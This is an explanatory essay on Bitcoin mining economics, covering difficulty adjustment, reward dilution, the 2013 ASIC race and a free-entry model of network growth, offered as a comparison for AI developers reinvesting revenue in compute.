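# The Bitcoin mining hardware race as a comparison for revenue-funded AI compute races

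## How Bitcoin mining turns revenue into hardware

Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs without a bank or any other central record-keeper. It went live in January 2009, a few months after a person or group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the design. People and companies called miners add new payments to the currency's shared record and earn newly created bitcoins for this work. Miners have competed by buying ever faster computers. They first used ordinary PCs, then graphics cards, and since 2013 mostly chips that can only mine.

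A Bitcoin miner can spend the coins its machines earn on more machines, which then earn more coins. Companies that train large AI models run a similar reinvestment loop. But in mining, the total payout in bitcoin stays the same no matter how much hardware miners run, and most of the industry's economics follow from this fixed payout.

### Guessing hashes

Every electronic currency needs a way to stop people from spending the same coin twice. A bank does this by keeping the official ledger. In the 2008 paper *Bitcoin*, Nakamoto proposed that a network of computers keep the ledger instead, hashing transactions into a chain that nobody could change without redoing the computational work.

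A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. Bitcoin uses SHA-256, a standard hash function whose output has 256 binary digits. The same input always gives the same output, but there is no practical way to recover the input from the output, and even the smallest change to the input gives an entirely different result. In *Pick a nonce and try a hash*, MacKenzie (2019) hashed *The Waste Land*, changed one letter, and got a hash that looked nothing like the first.

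A miner gathers waiting payments into a block and hashes a short header. The header contains a summary of the payments, the time, the hash of the previous block and a nonce, which is a number the miner can change freely. Other computers on the network accept the block only if its hash is no larger than a target, t. Prat and Walter (2018), in *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining*, write this condition as h(header) ≤ t, where h is SHA-256 applied twice. The miner can't use the hash of one nonce to predict the hash of another, so the only method is to guess. There are over four billion possible nonces, but nowadays usually none of them works, so the machine changes another field in the block and goes through the nonces again.

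Finding a winning guess takes a vast number of calculations on average, but checking one takes a single quick calculation. A valid hash is therefore proof of work, or evidence that somebody spent the computing power. That power is usually measured by hashrate, the number of guesses a machine or the whole network makes per second. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) estimated that the network was running at close to 800 EH/s (one EH/s is a billion billion guesses a second). At that rate, a block took about 480 sextillion guesses.

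Mining is more like a lottery than a race, because a miner with 1% of the guesses wins about 1% of the blocks, whereas the fastest runner in a race nearly always wins. Prat and Walter describe this as constant returns to scale, since two machines find blocks twice as often as one.

A small miner working alone earns rewards too rarely to rely on them. In July 2017, according to Prat and Walter, the best machine on sale made 14 trillion guesses a second, while the whole network made 10 quintillion (10 EH/s). One machine working alone would have found a block about once in 13.6 years (calculated from their figures). Most miners therefore join a mining pool, which combines many owners' machines and divides the rewards among them. Each machine sends the pool hashes that meet an easier target than the network's, and the pool uses these to measure how much work each member did.

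### A prize fixed in bitcoin

Whoever finds a block collects the block reward, which consists of newly created bitcoins and the fees that users attach to their payments. Fees made up only about 6% of the total in 2024, according to the University of Cambridge. The new coins follow a schedule in the software. A block paid 50 bitcoins in 2009, and the amount halves every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years. For block number B the formula is

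50 × (1/2)^⌊B/210,000⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The payments add up to a limit of 21 million bitcoins. The halving of April 2024, at block 840,000, cut the payment to 3.125 bitcoins. The next falls at block 1,050,000, which at ten minutes a block means 2028. A miner cannot get round the schedule by writing itself a larger reward, because the other computers on the network would reject the block.

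Faster machines would run through this schedule early if the protocol did not adjust the difficulty, which sets how many guesses a block takes on average. Doubling the difficulty halves the target, which doubles the expected number of guesses. The software resets the difficulty every 2,016 blocks, or about every two weeks, to keep blocks about ten minutes apart. Suppose miners add 10% to the network's hashrate just after a reset. Blocks then arrive every 9.1 minutes, the 2,016 blocks take 12.7 days, and the software raises the difficulty by 10%, which brings the interval back to ten minutes. When the price of bitcoin falls and miners who cannot pay their electricity bills switch off, blocks slow down and the next reset lowers the difficulty.

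Miners add a block about every ten minutes, or 144 a day. Each block creates 3.125 new bitcoins, so miners worldwide receive 450 a day. *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017) gives 1,800 a day because it predates the last two halvings of the block reward.

The protocol does not set the price of a bitcoin, so the dollar value of the coins issued each day varies with the market. At the University of Cambridge's price of $93,390 for the end of 2024, the day's 450 coins were worth about $42 million. Miners track their income through hashprice, the daily revenue in dollars from one unit of hashrate, usually one PH/s (a thousandth of an EH/s). Dividing $42 million by the 795,700 PH/s then running gives about $53. The University of Cambridge used $54.3, and fees would account for a small difference like this.

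Hashprice can fall even when the price of bitcoin rises. Between the start of 2020 and the end of 2024, bitcoin's price rose by 1,209%, but hashprice fell by 60% because two halvings cut the new coins per block by three quarters and difficulty rose by 734%. Together, 13.09 times the price, a quarter of the coins and 8.34 times the difficulty leave about 39% of the original revenue per unit of computing power, which roughly matches the 60% fall.

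### Where the money goes

Miners earn bitcoin but pay most of their bills in ordinary money (Harvey-Buschel and Kisagun, 2016, *Bitcoin Mining Decentralization via Cost Analysis*), so they sell coins, though not always immediately. The protocol makes them wait for 100 further blocks, nearly 17 hours, before they can transfer a new reward, and some larger miners hold coins through a slump, hoping for a better price.

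Electricity is miners' largest running cost. In mid-2024 the University of Cambridge surveyed 49 mining firms that together accounted for nearly half of the network's hashrate. The median firm paid $45 per megawatt-hour, and electricity made up about 81% of cash operating expenses. Those expenses exclude depreciation, the machines' loss in value, so they understate what hardware costs a miner over time.

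Every bitcoin sells at the market price, and every unit of hashrate earns much the same, so miners compete on cost. At the hashprice of $54.3, with power at $40 per megawatt-hour, a machine that used 30 joules per trillion hashes cost $29 a day per PH/s to run and left a margin of $25. At $80 per megawatt-hour, the same machine lost $3 a day. A machine that used 15 joules still left a margin of $25 at the higher power price, which shows why miners with expensive electricity want the newest chips most.

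Prat and Walter describe how a mining machine's revenue falls as more powerful hardware joins the network, until it no longer covers the cost of electricity and the owner turns the machine off. Taylor reports that mining difficulty grew by an average factor of 1.137 every two weeks from 2009 to 2017. At that pace, a machine would earn nearly 57% of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months and another 25% in the next three. Its lifetime total would be about 8.4 times what it earned in its first two weeks.

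Mining machines have since stayed useful for longer than when a machine earned most of its income in one season. The University of Cambridge calculated that, with power at $50 per megawatt-hour, a machine that was among the best in 2020 would have earned more than its electricity cost through the end of 2024, despite two halvings. Its margin varied between 91% and under 10%, and the calculation excludes the purchase price.

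### Dilution in numbers

In this illustrative example, a miner owns 10 of a network's 100 units of hashrate, so it earns 10% of the 450 new bitcoins issued each day, or 45. The table shows the miner's position after various rounds of buying, leaving out fees and assuming that all machines are alike.

| Who doubles | Miner's hashrate | Network hashrate | Miner's share | New bitcoins a day | Miner's power bill |
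|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 100 | 10% | 45 | unchanged |
| This miner only | 20 | 110 | 18.2% | 81.8 | doubled |
| Everyone else | 10 | 190 | 5.3% | 23.7 | unchanged |
| Everyone | 20 | 200 | 10% | 45 | doubled |

If only one miner doubles its hardware, its income rises substantially but less than doubles, because its new machines also increase the network's total computing power, which determines each miner's share. The larger the miner, the smaller its percentage gain. A miner that started with 50 of the 100 units and doubled would have 100 of 150, and its income would rise by only a third. The extra coins come from the other miners, whose income in the second row falls from 405 bitcoins a day to 368.2 even though they are still running all their machines.

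When every miner doubles its hashrate, each one's share of the network and daily coins return to their original levels. At an unchanged bitcoin price, dollar revenues do too, but every miner now has twice the power bill and new machines to pay for. Users benefit because a higher hashrate makes the ledger harder to attack, but the miners as a group would have been better off not expanding. Yet any single miner earns fewer coins if it doesn't expand. If the others double, it earns 23.7 coins a day by staying the same size and 45 by doubling too. Whether the extra coins are worth the money depends on the price of machines and power.

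Dilution is delayed until the network next resets its mining difficulty. Harvey-Buschel and Kisagun write a miner's daily revenue as its share of the network, X/(h₀ + X), times the dollar value of a block reward, times the number of blocks found that day, where X is the miner's hashrate and h₀ is everyone else's. The number of blocks is proportional to (h₀ + X) divided by the difficulty, so the network total cancels out, and revenue is proportional to the miner's own hashrate times the reward, divided by the difficulty. Rivals' purchases therefore don't reduce a miner's revenue until the next reset. If the miner in the example switches on its new machines just after a reset, it earns 90 bitcoins a day for nearly two weeks while the others still earn 405. After the next reset, everyone's income falls by one eleventh, which brings the total back to 450.

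MacKenzie calls the result a treadmill. It also explains why better chips have not reduced the industry's electricity use. If every miner switched to machines that did twice as many hashes on the same power, the difficulty would double, and each miner would have the same earnings and power bill as before. The pressure to buy comes from other miners' purchases, not from any requirement in the software. Prat and Walter trace this pressure to free entry, which means that anyone can buy machines and join whenever it would be profitable.

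### From PCs to mining chips

The first miners used the central processors (CPUs) of ordinary computers. At the initial difficulty, a handful of processor cores trying about 7 million hashes a second could find a block every ten minutes. But hashing is simple arithmetic, and a machine can try many nonces at once. Graphics processors (GPUs), sold for video games, are good at this kind of repetition. The first person on record to mine with one, in 2010, was soon winning far more than his share of the new coins, and Nakamoto persuaded him to hold back so that others could earn some. By October 2010 anyone could download GPU mining software. Taylor remarks that owners of a rig that was "literally minting cash" naturally wanted to scale up. They hung five graphics cards over a cheap motherboard, and successful miners moved out of their homes and into warehouses with industrial power.

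In June 2011 developers released mining code for FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after manufacture. FPGAs cost more than graphics cards of the same speed but used as little as a fifth of the energy, so the energy savings made up for the higher price after a year or two. Few FPGAs were profitable for that long, because miners began receiving ASICs in January 2013. ASICs are chips built for one task, in this case computing Bitcoin's hash function, and they made graphics cards and then FPGAs unprofitable to run. The examples below come from Taylor.

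| Hardware | In use from | Example | Millions of hashes a second | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 2009 | Intel Core i7-990x | 33 | not given |
| GPU | 2010 | AMD 7970 | 675 | $450 |
| FPGA | 2011 | Four-chip board | 860 | $1,060 |
| ASIC | 2013 | Bitmain Antminer S9 (a later model) | 13,500,000 | $2,100 |

The Antminer did roughly 4,000 times as much hashing per dollar as the graphics card (calculated from the table), but the reward did not grow to match. Harvey-Buschel and Kisagun observe that each new kind of hardware reduced older machines' share of the network and cut their owners' earnings. Hardware kept improving after the first ASICs, and the network grew from 2.4 EH/s at the end of 2016 to 795.7 EH/s at the end of 2024, according to the University of Cambridge. A machine that ran throughout that period would have ended it earning about 1/1,300 as many new bitcoins a day as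 at the start, after also accounting for two halvings of the reward.

ASICs also made mining hardware a riskier purchase. A miner who stopped using GPUs could sell them to gamers, but an ASIC has no use outside mining. When mining returns fall, its owner can sell it only to other miners, who face the same poor returns.

### The question for AI

AI developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train frontier AI models, also sell the output of computing and buy chips with the proceeds. Suppose one developer doubles its chips while its rivals do nothing. If total customer spending were fixed, the table of miners would describe the outcome fairly well, and the rivals could win back their shares by doubling too. But no protocol fixes what customers spend on AI, and developers may not be able to get the chips they want. A lead built on reinvested revenue might therefore grow with each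 round of buying, as it must for one company to outgrow all the others, or rivals might still compete it away as miners do.

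## The first mining-chip makers, 2012 to 2016

Mining's largest private hardware lead came in 2013, when a few small companies had the first ASICs and everyone else still mined with graphics cards and FPGAs. One of them, ASICMINER, planned to keep its chips and mine with them, while Avalon, Butterfly Labs and KnCMiner began by selling machines to other miners. ASICMINER's history is therefore mining's closest test of the reinvestment loop. Within a few months it had more money than it could use, but by the end of 2013 several rivals had better chips.

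| Company | Money for its first chip | First machines | Highest share of the network | What ended its lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon | Pre-sale of 300 machines | January 2013 | 40% to 50%, split among its customers (calculated) | Rivals' chips and its own chip sales |
| ASICMINER | Shares sold for bitcoin | February 2013 | About 25% in mid-2013; a later claim of 40% | No second chip until March 2014 |
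| Butterfly Labs | Pre-orders and venture capital | Steady deliveries by July 2013 | No reliable figure | It never had one, because it delivered late |
| KnCMiner | Advance sales of machines | October 2013 | No reliable figure | Rivals' equally advanced chips |

### Raising the money

A company that wants its own chip must first pay for masks, the patterned plates a foundry uses to print the design onto silicon. Their price depends on the manufacturing process. Chipmakers name each process by a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number usually means a newer process that fits more circuits into the same area. The blogger mrb (2013) estimated in *The Insane Bitcoin ASIC Race* that developing a 110 nm chip cost $200,000 to $300,000. *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (Taylor, 2013) puts the masks for a 65 nm chip at $500,000. Bitcoin enthusiasts could raise sums like these among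 themselves, and Taylor describes how early adopters organised and financed the new industry.

In June 2012 Butterfly Labs, a Kansas company that already sold FPGA miners, became the first to open pre-orders for ASIC machines. It offered three, priced from $149 to $30,000, and took more than $250,000 on the first day. It also announced venture capital from unnamed investors (mrb, 2012, *Company Announces 65nm Chip for Mining Bitcoins, Funded with Venture Capital*). Taylor estimates that at the advertised speeds, the machines would have earned 20 to 50 times as many bitcoins per dollar as graphics cards.

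Three Chinese founders started ASICMINER the following month. They wanted to stop Butterfly Labs from becoming the only seller of mining ASICs, which might have given it control of the ledger. They planned to run the chips themselves and pass the coins on to shareholders. In August 2012 they sold shares on GLBSE, an online exchange that traded in bitcoin.

Accounts of that sale conflict. Taylor counts 163,962 shares, worth about $160,000. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *ASICMiner Starts Hashing* (2013), investors bought 7.5% of future profits at a company valuation of 40,000 bitcoins. A 7.5% stake would have raised 3,000 bitcoins, or about $30,000 at the time, which is too little to pay for a chip. Taylor's other figures imply an issue price of 0.1 bitcoin per share. At that price, a valuation of 40,000 bitcoins would mean 400,000 shares, and the public would have bought 41% of them.

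Avalon's founders, who had made a popular FPGA board, sold all 300 machines they offered at $1,299 each before they had a chip. The $390,000 covered development at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. Another project, bASIC, took orders for a 90 nm machine but built a few prototypes at most, and closed while its customers waited for refunds.

### Shares of the network in 2013

On 30 January 2013, Jeff Garzik, a Bitcoin developer, became the first customer to receive an ASIC miner. His Avalon machine made 66 billion guesses a second (66 GH/s) and at first earned 11 to 15 bitcoins a day. It paid for itself in nine days. ASICMINER switched on its first chips on 14 February, so Avalon was the only supplier of working ASICs for 15 days.

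The network was then running at about 25 TH/s (one TH/s is a thousand GH/s). Avalon's first 300 machines had a combined capacity of nearly 20 TH/s, though many were not yet running. ASICMINER's first batch had a capacity of 12 TH/s. Bitcoin Magazine expected the network to reach 40 to 50 TH/s once both batches were online. On those figures, Avalon machines would have made up 40% to 50% of the network and ASICMINER's 24% to 30%. But Avalon's customers owned its machines, so nobody could reinvest the proceeds as a single fund.

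Avalon took a growing share of the gains through its prices. It offered 600 more machines on 2 February at 75 bitcoins each, then worth $1,600, and another 600 on 25 March at the same bitcoin price, by then worth $5,500. Both batches sold out almost immediately. Avalon then sold bare chips in lots of 10,000 for others to build machines around. Taylor counts more than 100 lots at about $78,000 each, or some $7.8 million. At 300 chips per machine, a million chips would have added roughly 220 TH/s, more than the whole network had at the end of June.

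ASICMINER's share is less certain. At the end of June, Bitcoin Magazine's *BTCGuild Starts Selling ASICMiner USBs, Sells Out in 40 Minutes* (2013) put it at 25% of a network of 150 TH/s. *ASICMINER Weekly Write-Up* (Aahzmundus, 2013), a pseudonymous newsletter for shareholders, gave 15.3% on 3 July, 19.3% on 10 July and 13.2% on 17 July. Part of the gap comes from the size of the network, which the 3 July figures imply was about 193 TH/s. The newsletter also mentioned suspicions that ASICMINER was selling hashing power to other mining pools, in which case its own blocks would understate its size.

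The evidence for higher figures is weaker. In *we can all relax now*, the developer Todd (2013) recalled that ASICMINER had been big enough a few months earlier to attempt an attack he thought possible with about 30% of the network. He was unsure of his memory and gave no figure for the company. A much later tutorial by the cryptocurrency exchange OKX puts the peak at about 40%, without a date or data. The share could have been that high in spring 2013, but estimates from the time support only 13% to 25% for early summer. The company therefore held a large share for at least five months, from its first full batch until July. By November, Todd was describing its peak as past, and another group, GHash.IO, had 22%.

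### What a late machine costs

Because the network grew so quickly, the delivery date could matter more than the price of the machine. Suppose that the network's hashrate grows at a continuous rate g per month, the bitcoin price stays flat, and a machine earns R in its first month at its starting rate. Its share of the network shrinks at the same rate g, so after t months it earns at a rate of R × e^(−gt). Adding up all future months gives lifetime revenue of R/g. If the machine arrives d months late, it misses the best-paid months, and the total falls to

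(R/g) × e^(−gd)

With R at $1,000 and g at 0.4, or 40% a month, a punctual machine earns $2,500 over its life before power costs.

| Delivery | Lifetime revenue | Lost to the delay |
|---|---|---|
| On time | $2,500 | none |
| 1 month late | $1,680 | 33% |
| 2 months late | $1,120 | 55% |
| 3 months late | $750 | 70% |
| 6 months late | $230 | 91% |

A miner who paid $1,500 for the machine would make $1,000 before electricity costs if it arrived on time and lose about $380 if it arrived two months late.

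Bitcoin Magazine's figures of 25 TH/s in mid-February 2013 and 150 TH/s at the end of June give a growth rate of almost exactly 40% a month. This was well above the long-run average of about 28% a month, based on the growth in difficulty that Taylor reports for 2009 to 2017. Prat and Walter leave this period out when they apply their free-entry model. By June 2014 the network was doubling every three months, according to Ethereum Blog (2014), or growing at about 23% a month. At that rate, a two-month delay costs 37% of lifetime revenue.

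The assumption of a flat price fits 2013 poorly. Garzik's first coins were worth about $19 each, and by the end of June a bitcoin was worth about $94. A machine's income in dollars therefore fell far more slowly than its income in coins, so late machines could still make a profit in dollars. But their owners might have done better by buying bitcoins and holding them.

Customers of Butterfly Labs were in this position. The company had aimed to ship in October or November 2012, but its chip used four to eight times as much power as expected, so the company had to redesign every machine. The smallest model needed two chips instead of one to reach its advertised speed. Deliveries were steady by July 2013, when Cawrey (2013), in *Inside Butterfly Labs*, described them as one cause of the rapid rise in mining difficulty. The company needed nearly a year to clear its backlog.

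A customer who paid $1,299 in August 2012 for the company's 60 GH/s model could instead have bought about 130 bitcoins at that month's exchange rate, with no power to pay for. A machine delivered in mid-February 2013 would have earned 8.6 bitcoins a day at first, and about 660 over its life if the network kept growing at 40% a month. One delivered at the end of June would have earned 1.4 a day at first, and about 110 over its life at the same growth rate. The delay of four and a half months thus turned an excellent investment into a worse one than buying and holding bitcoins.

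Delay also hurt Butterfly Labs. It had announced its machines before ASICMINER existed, but by the time it could deliver them in quantity, better chips were on the way. Its own 28 nm chip did not appear until August 2014. CoinDesk's *Most Influential in Blockchain 2017 #10* (2017) reports that US regulators shut the company down.

### Better chips from the same foundries

The first ASICs were crude. Their designers copied FPGA layouts and used old, cheap manufacturing processes, because any working ASIC would easily beat a graphics card. These chips' success attracted venture capital and experienced chip engineers, who could design for a known target.

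BitFury had a 55 nm chip by mid-June 2013, four and a half months after Garzik's delivery. The chip used 0.8 watts per GH/s, compared with about 7.6 for ASICMINER's 130 nm chip. A data center operator paid for the development and took the first 40,000 chips. Taylor gives 2.5 GH/s per chip, so they totaled 100 TH/s, equal to two thirds of the network's hash rate at the end of June. GHash.IO, the group with 22% in November, described itself as a private mining pool running BitFury hardware.

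By June 2013, the Swedish company KnCMiner was taking advance orders at prices as low as $19 per GH/s, with delivery in September at the earliest. ASICMINER was then selling small USB miners for about $280 per GH/s (calculated from the price in bitcoin), but buyers could use them immediately. KnCMiner had a 28 nm chip from TSMC in October, slightly later than promised but before its competitors had theirs. Two American start-ups, HashFast and CoinTerra, followed before the end of the year.

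The 28 nm chips from these three companies were made on a newer process than BitFury's and cost less per unit of hashrate, but they used more electricity, at over 1.1 watts per GH/s. BitFury had also spent months deploying its chips in bulk, which HashFast and CoinTerra had not expected, and this contributed to both companies going out of business.

KnCMiner lasted longer. Bitcoin Wiki's *List of Bitcoin mining ASICs* lists a 20 nm chip in June 2014 and a 16 nm chip in February 2015, and names the venture capital firm Accel Partners among the company's backers. KnCMiner moved from selling machines to mining for itself, and went bankrupt in 2016. Its last chip's claimed 0.07 watts per GH/s was about what Taylor reports for BitFury's machines in 2017, so the chip was not obviously inferior. CoinDesk attributes the bankruptcy to lawsuits and poor performance. The move to mining probably also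 left KnCMiner more exposed to falls in mining income. A company that sells machines is paid upfront, so its customers bear those losses.

### Why ASICMINER fell behind

ASICMINER might have lost its lead because it ran out of money, because it had no better chip to buy, or because it sold machines and paid dividends when it should have expanded.

A shortage of money is the least likely of these. Bitcoin Magazine reported that success and the rising bitcoin price had left the company with far more money than it had expected. Its dividends are consistent with that. In the three weeks to 17 July 2013 it paid 0.069 bitcoin a share. If all 400,000 shares received this, the company paid out about 27,600 bitcoins, or $2.6 million at the exchange rate of late June, which was five times the cost of a set of 65 nm masks. Even if only the publicly sold shares received dividends, the total was over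 $1 million. Aahzmundus's running averages imply that shareholders who had bought at 0.1 bitcoin a share had by then received about 0.31 bitcoin a share in dividends, and their shares traded above 4 bitcoins.

The company sold hardware that it could have kept. It had trouble expanding its data center, and by mid-2013 it could produce more machines than it had room for. If every company share received the dividend, part of the payout must have come from these sales, because a miner with the shares of total mining that Aahzmundus reported would have mined only about 12,000 bitcoins in those three weeks.

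Selling a machine could also earn more than mining with it. *Bitcoin grows up, gets its own hardware*, a post from Princeton University's technology policy center (CITP), discussed why anyone would sell a machine that paid for itself in days. One explanation it considered was that makers such as Avalon could raise money for production only by selling in advance. Butterfly Labs said that it wanted to spread the hardware widely so that nobody could control the network. Neither explanation fits ASICMINER in June 2013, but the price of its USB miners does. Each stick cost 1 bitcoin and made 336 million guesses a second. Even with free electricity, it would have earned about 0.008 bitcoin a day at the end of June, or 0.6 bitcoin over its life if the network kept growing at 40% a month. ASICMINER therefore came out ahead in bitcoins on each sale, although it gave up some of its share of the network.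 The mining pool BTC Guild sold 1,000 of the sticks in 40 minutes.

ASICMINER's decision to sell machines helps explain why its share stopped rising, but keeping every machine would not have preserved its lead for long. By June 2014 the network was running at about 100 PH/s, according to the Ethereum Blog. To hold 15% of that, ASICMINER would have needed 15 PH/s, about 500 times what it ran in July 2013. Its original design would have required about 45 million chips and 114 megawatts of power to reach that level. The best 28 nm machines, at 0.7 watts per GH/s, could have produced the same hashrate with less than 11 megawatts.

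The lack of a new chip is therefore the best-supported explanation. ASICMINER dropped its planned 65 nm chip before production. Its second chip, a 40 nm design, appeared on 28 March 2014, fifteen months after the first. By then Avalon, BitFury and the newcomer Bitmain, which would later dominate the industry, all had 55 nm chips, and several other companies had 28 nm chips. ASICMINER got a 28 nm prototype from TSMC in September 2014 but apparently never put it into production. CoinDesk reports that the founders later disappeared.

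It is unclear why the company dropped its 65 nm chip, so its financial choices may still have played some part. It could have spent the money it paid out as dividends on more engineers, or on developing two designs at once in case one failed. But money alone did not produce a good chip on time, as Butterfly Labs showed.

The first ASIC owners earned very high returns because the jump from graphics cards was so large. Anyone with a competent design and a few hundred thousand dollars could make the same jump, since foundries such as TSMC, GlobalFoundries and UMC made mining chips for competing customers. An early miner could use its income to buy more hashrate, but it could not stop the foundries from making a better chip for somebody else. ASICMINER had an enormous lead over miners with older hardware in February 2013, but by June it was no longer ahead of other chip designers.

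## Free entry and the growth of the network, 2011 to 2017

ASICMINER lost its lead because rival designers could order chips from the same foundries. The designers' customers could enter the industry even more easily, since they needed only a machine, cheap power and free software. Prat and Walter modelled this free entry and used the model to reproduce the network's growth from the dollar price of bitcoin. In the model, competition caps what a unit of hashrate can earn, and the cap falls every year as hardware improves. A miner who buys machines with mining income pays the same price and faces the same cap as a newcomer with savings or a loan.

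### Income per unit of hashrate

The model starts from the dollar income of one unit of hashrate, which is hashprice under another name:

P = R/Q

Here R is the dollar value of the rewards that the whole network earns in a given period, and Q is the network's hashrate.

Bitcoin's protocol ensures that doubling the hashrate halves P. In most industries, economists have to estimate how far prices fall when producers sell more, because that depends on what customers want. Prat and Walter therefore regard mining as an unusually clean place to test theories of competition. They take the price of bitcoin as given and don't try to explain it.

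Buyers can't resell an ASIC for use outside mining, and the price of bitcoin swings widely, which complicates the decision to buy one. As a result, some levels of mining income are too low to justify buying new machines but high enough for existing owners to keep mining.

### How the ceiling works

Suppose that a unit of hashrate costs I to buy and C a year to power, and that investors discount future money at a rate r. If the machine runs for ever, its electricity costs C/r in today's money, and its total cost is

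K = I + C/r

Whenever the expected income from a new machine is worth more than K, miners buy machines, which raises Q and lowers P. Prat and Walter show that miners buy only when P reaches a ceiling, and that their purchases keep P from rising above it.

They assume that the price and power cost of a unit of hashrate both fall at a constant rate a. Hardware efficiency is then A(t) = e^(at), and the ceiling at time t is P₀/A(t), where P₀ is the ceiling at the start. Its value is

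P₀ = K × β(r − α)/(β − 1)

where α is the expected yearly growth of the reward, σ is its volatility, and β is the positive solution of

(σ²/2)β(β − 1) + (α + a)β − (a + r) = 0

For the period beginning in October 2014, their estimates imply α = 0.46, σ² = 0.54 and a = 0.76, with r set at 0.10. These values give a β of about 0.75 and a ceiling of 1.06 times K. They put K at $1,825 for one TH/s, so the ceiling was about $1,940 a year, or $5.30 a day (calculated from their values). A buyer therefore wanted a machine whose income on the day of purchase would, if it held steady, cover the machine's lifetime cost, including electricity, within a year, because that income would soon shrink.

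If P stayed at the falling ceiling, the machine's income would be worth about $2,250 in today's money. Its expected value is only $1,825, because P drops below the ceiling when bitcoin's price falls but can't rise above it when the price goes up. A more volatile bitcoin price therefore discourages miners from buying and raises the ceiling, since entry by other miners removes the gains from high prices but not the losses from low ones. Miners don't gain by waiting, as firms facing uncertainty can in many industries, because somebody else would buy first.

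Faster technical progress raises the initial ceiling too, because buyers need more income early to offset a quicker decline. *Mean Field Game Approach to Bitcoin Mining* (2020) uses a different mathematical method and reaches a consistent result, finding that faster progress lowers the hashrate in real terms and raises the value each machine generates.

### A price rise, step by step

To simulate the network, Prat and Walter use one rule:

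Q(t) = max[Q(t − 1), R(t)A(t)/P₀]

The second term is the hashrate at which P would equal the ceiling. If it is higher than yesterday's hashrate, miners buy enough machines to reach it. Otherwise they buy none, and the hashrate stays the same.

In the following illustration, the ceiling starts at $5 a day per TH/s and a is 0.76. Bitcoin's price rises by half and then falls back. Months in the last two rows are counted from the fall.

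| Moment | Daily reward, R | Efficiency, A | Ceiling | Network, Q | Income per TH/s, P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1.0 million | 1.00 | $5.00 | 200 PH/s | $5.00 |
| Price rises by half | $1.5 million | 1.00 | $5.00 | 300 PH/s | $5.00 |
| Price falls back | $1.0 million | 1.00 | $5.00 | 300 PH/s | $3.33 |
| 6.4 months later | $1.0 million | 1.50 | $3.33 | 300 PH/s | $3.33 |
| 12 months later | $1.0 million | 2.14 | $2.34 | 428 PH/s | $2.34 |

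A hypothetical miner owned 2 PH/s, or 1% of the network, at the start and never bought more. It earned $10,000 a day both before and after the price rise, because new machines reduced its share of the network enough to cancel the gain. When the price fell back, the new machines stayed on the network, and the miner's income dropped to $6,670 a day. Nobody bought new machines for the next 6.4 months. Then hardware became cheap enough to justify new purchases at the old bitcoin price, and after a year the miner earned $4,680 a day.

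New machines take time to arrive, so existing owners profit from a price rise until the new hardware is running. The rule leaves out that delay.

### The test against real data

In their 2018 working paper, Prat and Walter tested the rule on data from April 2011 to January 2013, when most miners used graphics cards, and from October 2014 to March 2017, when most used ASICs. They calculated R from bitcoin prices and the rewards recorded in each block. Nobody can observe the network's hashrate directly, so they estimated it from the difficulty and the number of blocks found each day.

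Each simulation began at the actual hashrate on the first day and ran to the end without correction. Prat and Walter fitted only two numbers, P₀ and a, choosing the pair that minimized the sum of squared percentage errors. They report 608 daily observations for the first period, although its stated dates span 672 days, and 913 for the second.

| Fitted value | April 2011 to January 2013 | October 2014 to March 2017 |
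|---|---|---|
| Rate of technical progress, a | 1.18 a year | 0.76 a year |
| Yearly fall in the cost of hashrate (calculated) | 69% | 53% |
| Total cost of one TH/s at the start, K | $5.6 million | $1,825 |

In the version of Moore's law they use, the price of computing halves every two years. That corresponds to a value of about 0.35 for a, or a fall of 29% a year. Mining hardware improved much faster because designers found savings specific to hashing, but these became harder to find as the technology matured.

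The simulated hashrate followed the real one closely over both periods. A trend line with two adjustable numbers can also follow a growing series, so the forecasts are a better test of the model. For the second period, Prat and Walter fitted the model to only the early data and predicted the rest. Even a short fitting period gave values of a and P₀ close to those for the full sample, and the predictions stayed accurate. They used the actual bitcoin price throughout, so they were forecasting how miners would respond to a known price. The first period didn't allow a useful forecast test, because the hashrate rose only near the beginning and end of that period.

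The errors came on days when bitcoin's price jumped by 30% or more. Miners couldn't get machines quickly enough, so P went above the ceiling. Prat and Walter found that P soon came back down because the hashrate caught up, not because bitcoin's price fell. This is strong evidence for free entry, since it shows that new machines removed an unusually high income.

They also point out that P stayed below the fitted ceiling most of the time. This adds less evidence because, under the rule, simulated income can never exceed the ceiling, so a close match between the simulated and real hashrates almost guarantees the result.

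The model was less accurate around the halving of July 2016. Real miners knew the halving was coming and could hold back purchases, but the simulated miners could not foresee it.

### How much miners reinvested

In the version published in 2021, Prat and Walter conclude that miners invested a significant share of their rewards in equipment and that their seigniorage, the profit from issuing new money, was limited.

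A simplified version of the model shows why the two findings go together. Suppose that electricity is free, the reward is constant in dollars, and P stays at the ceiling. The income of a machine then falls at rate a, and its lifetime income in today's money is P/(a + r). Free entry makes this equal to the machine's price, I, so P = (a + r)I. The network meanwhile grows at rate a, which means that miners spend aI a year on new machines for every unit they already run. The share of revenue they reinvest is therefore

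a/(a + r)

With a = 0.76 and r = 0.10, miners spend 88% of their revenue on new machines. The remaining 12% gives them a 10% yearly return on the value of their hardware. Real miners also pay for electricity, so they spend less than 88% of their total revenue on machines.

The same assumptions give a rough measure of what the reinvestment loop can do for one miner among many.

| Share of revenue the miner spends on machines | What happens to its share of the network |
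|---|---|
| None | Falls by 53% in the first year |
| 88% | Stays the same |
| All of it | Grows by about 10% a year |

A miner that reinvests everything doubles its share in about seven years, which is only as fast as money grows in any other investment that pays 10%. This growth in share depends on other owners taking their returns out. If every miner reinvested everything, the network would grow faster than the model allows, P would fall below the ceiling, and returns would drop below 10%.

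An outsider can buy the same machines at the same price, so a miner gains no advantage from having earned its money by mining. It would have an advantage if it could buy better or cheaper machines than everyone else, as ASICMINER briefly could.

### What difficulty does and doesn't do

*Market Structure in Bitcoin Mining* (Ma, Gans and Tourky, 2018) shows that free entry keeps miners' profits low. Many explanations of Bitcoin credit the difficulty adjustment instead. *Bitcoin and Energy Markets*, for example, says that the cost of mining a block stays close to the reward "thanks to the difficulty adjustment".

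They describe mining as a contest between N identical miners for a prize worth V dollars. Each miner spends c on computing and wins with probability 1/N, so its expected profit is V/N − c. As long as this is positive, more miners join. They stop when

N × c = V

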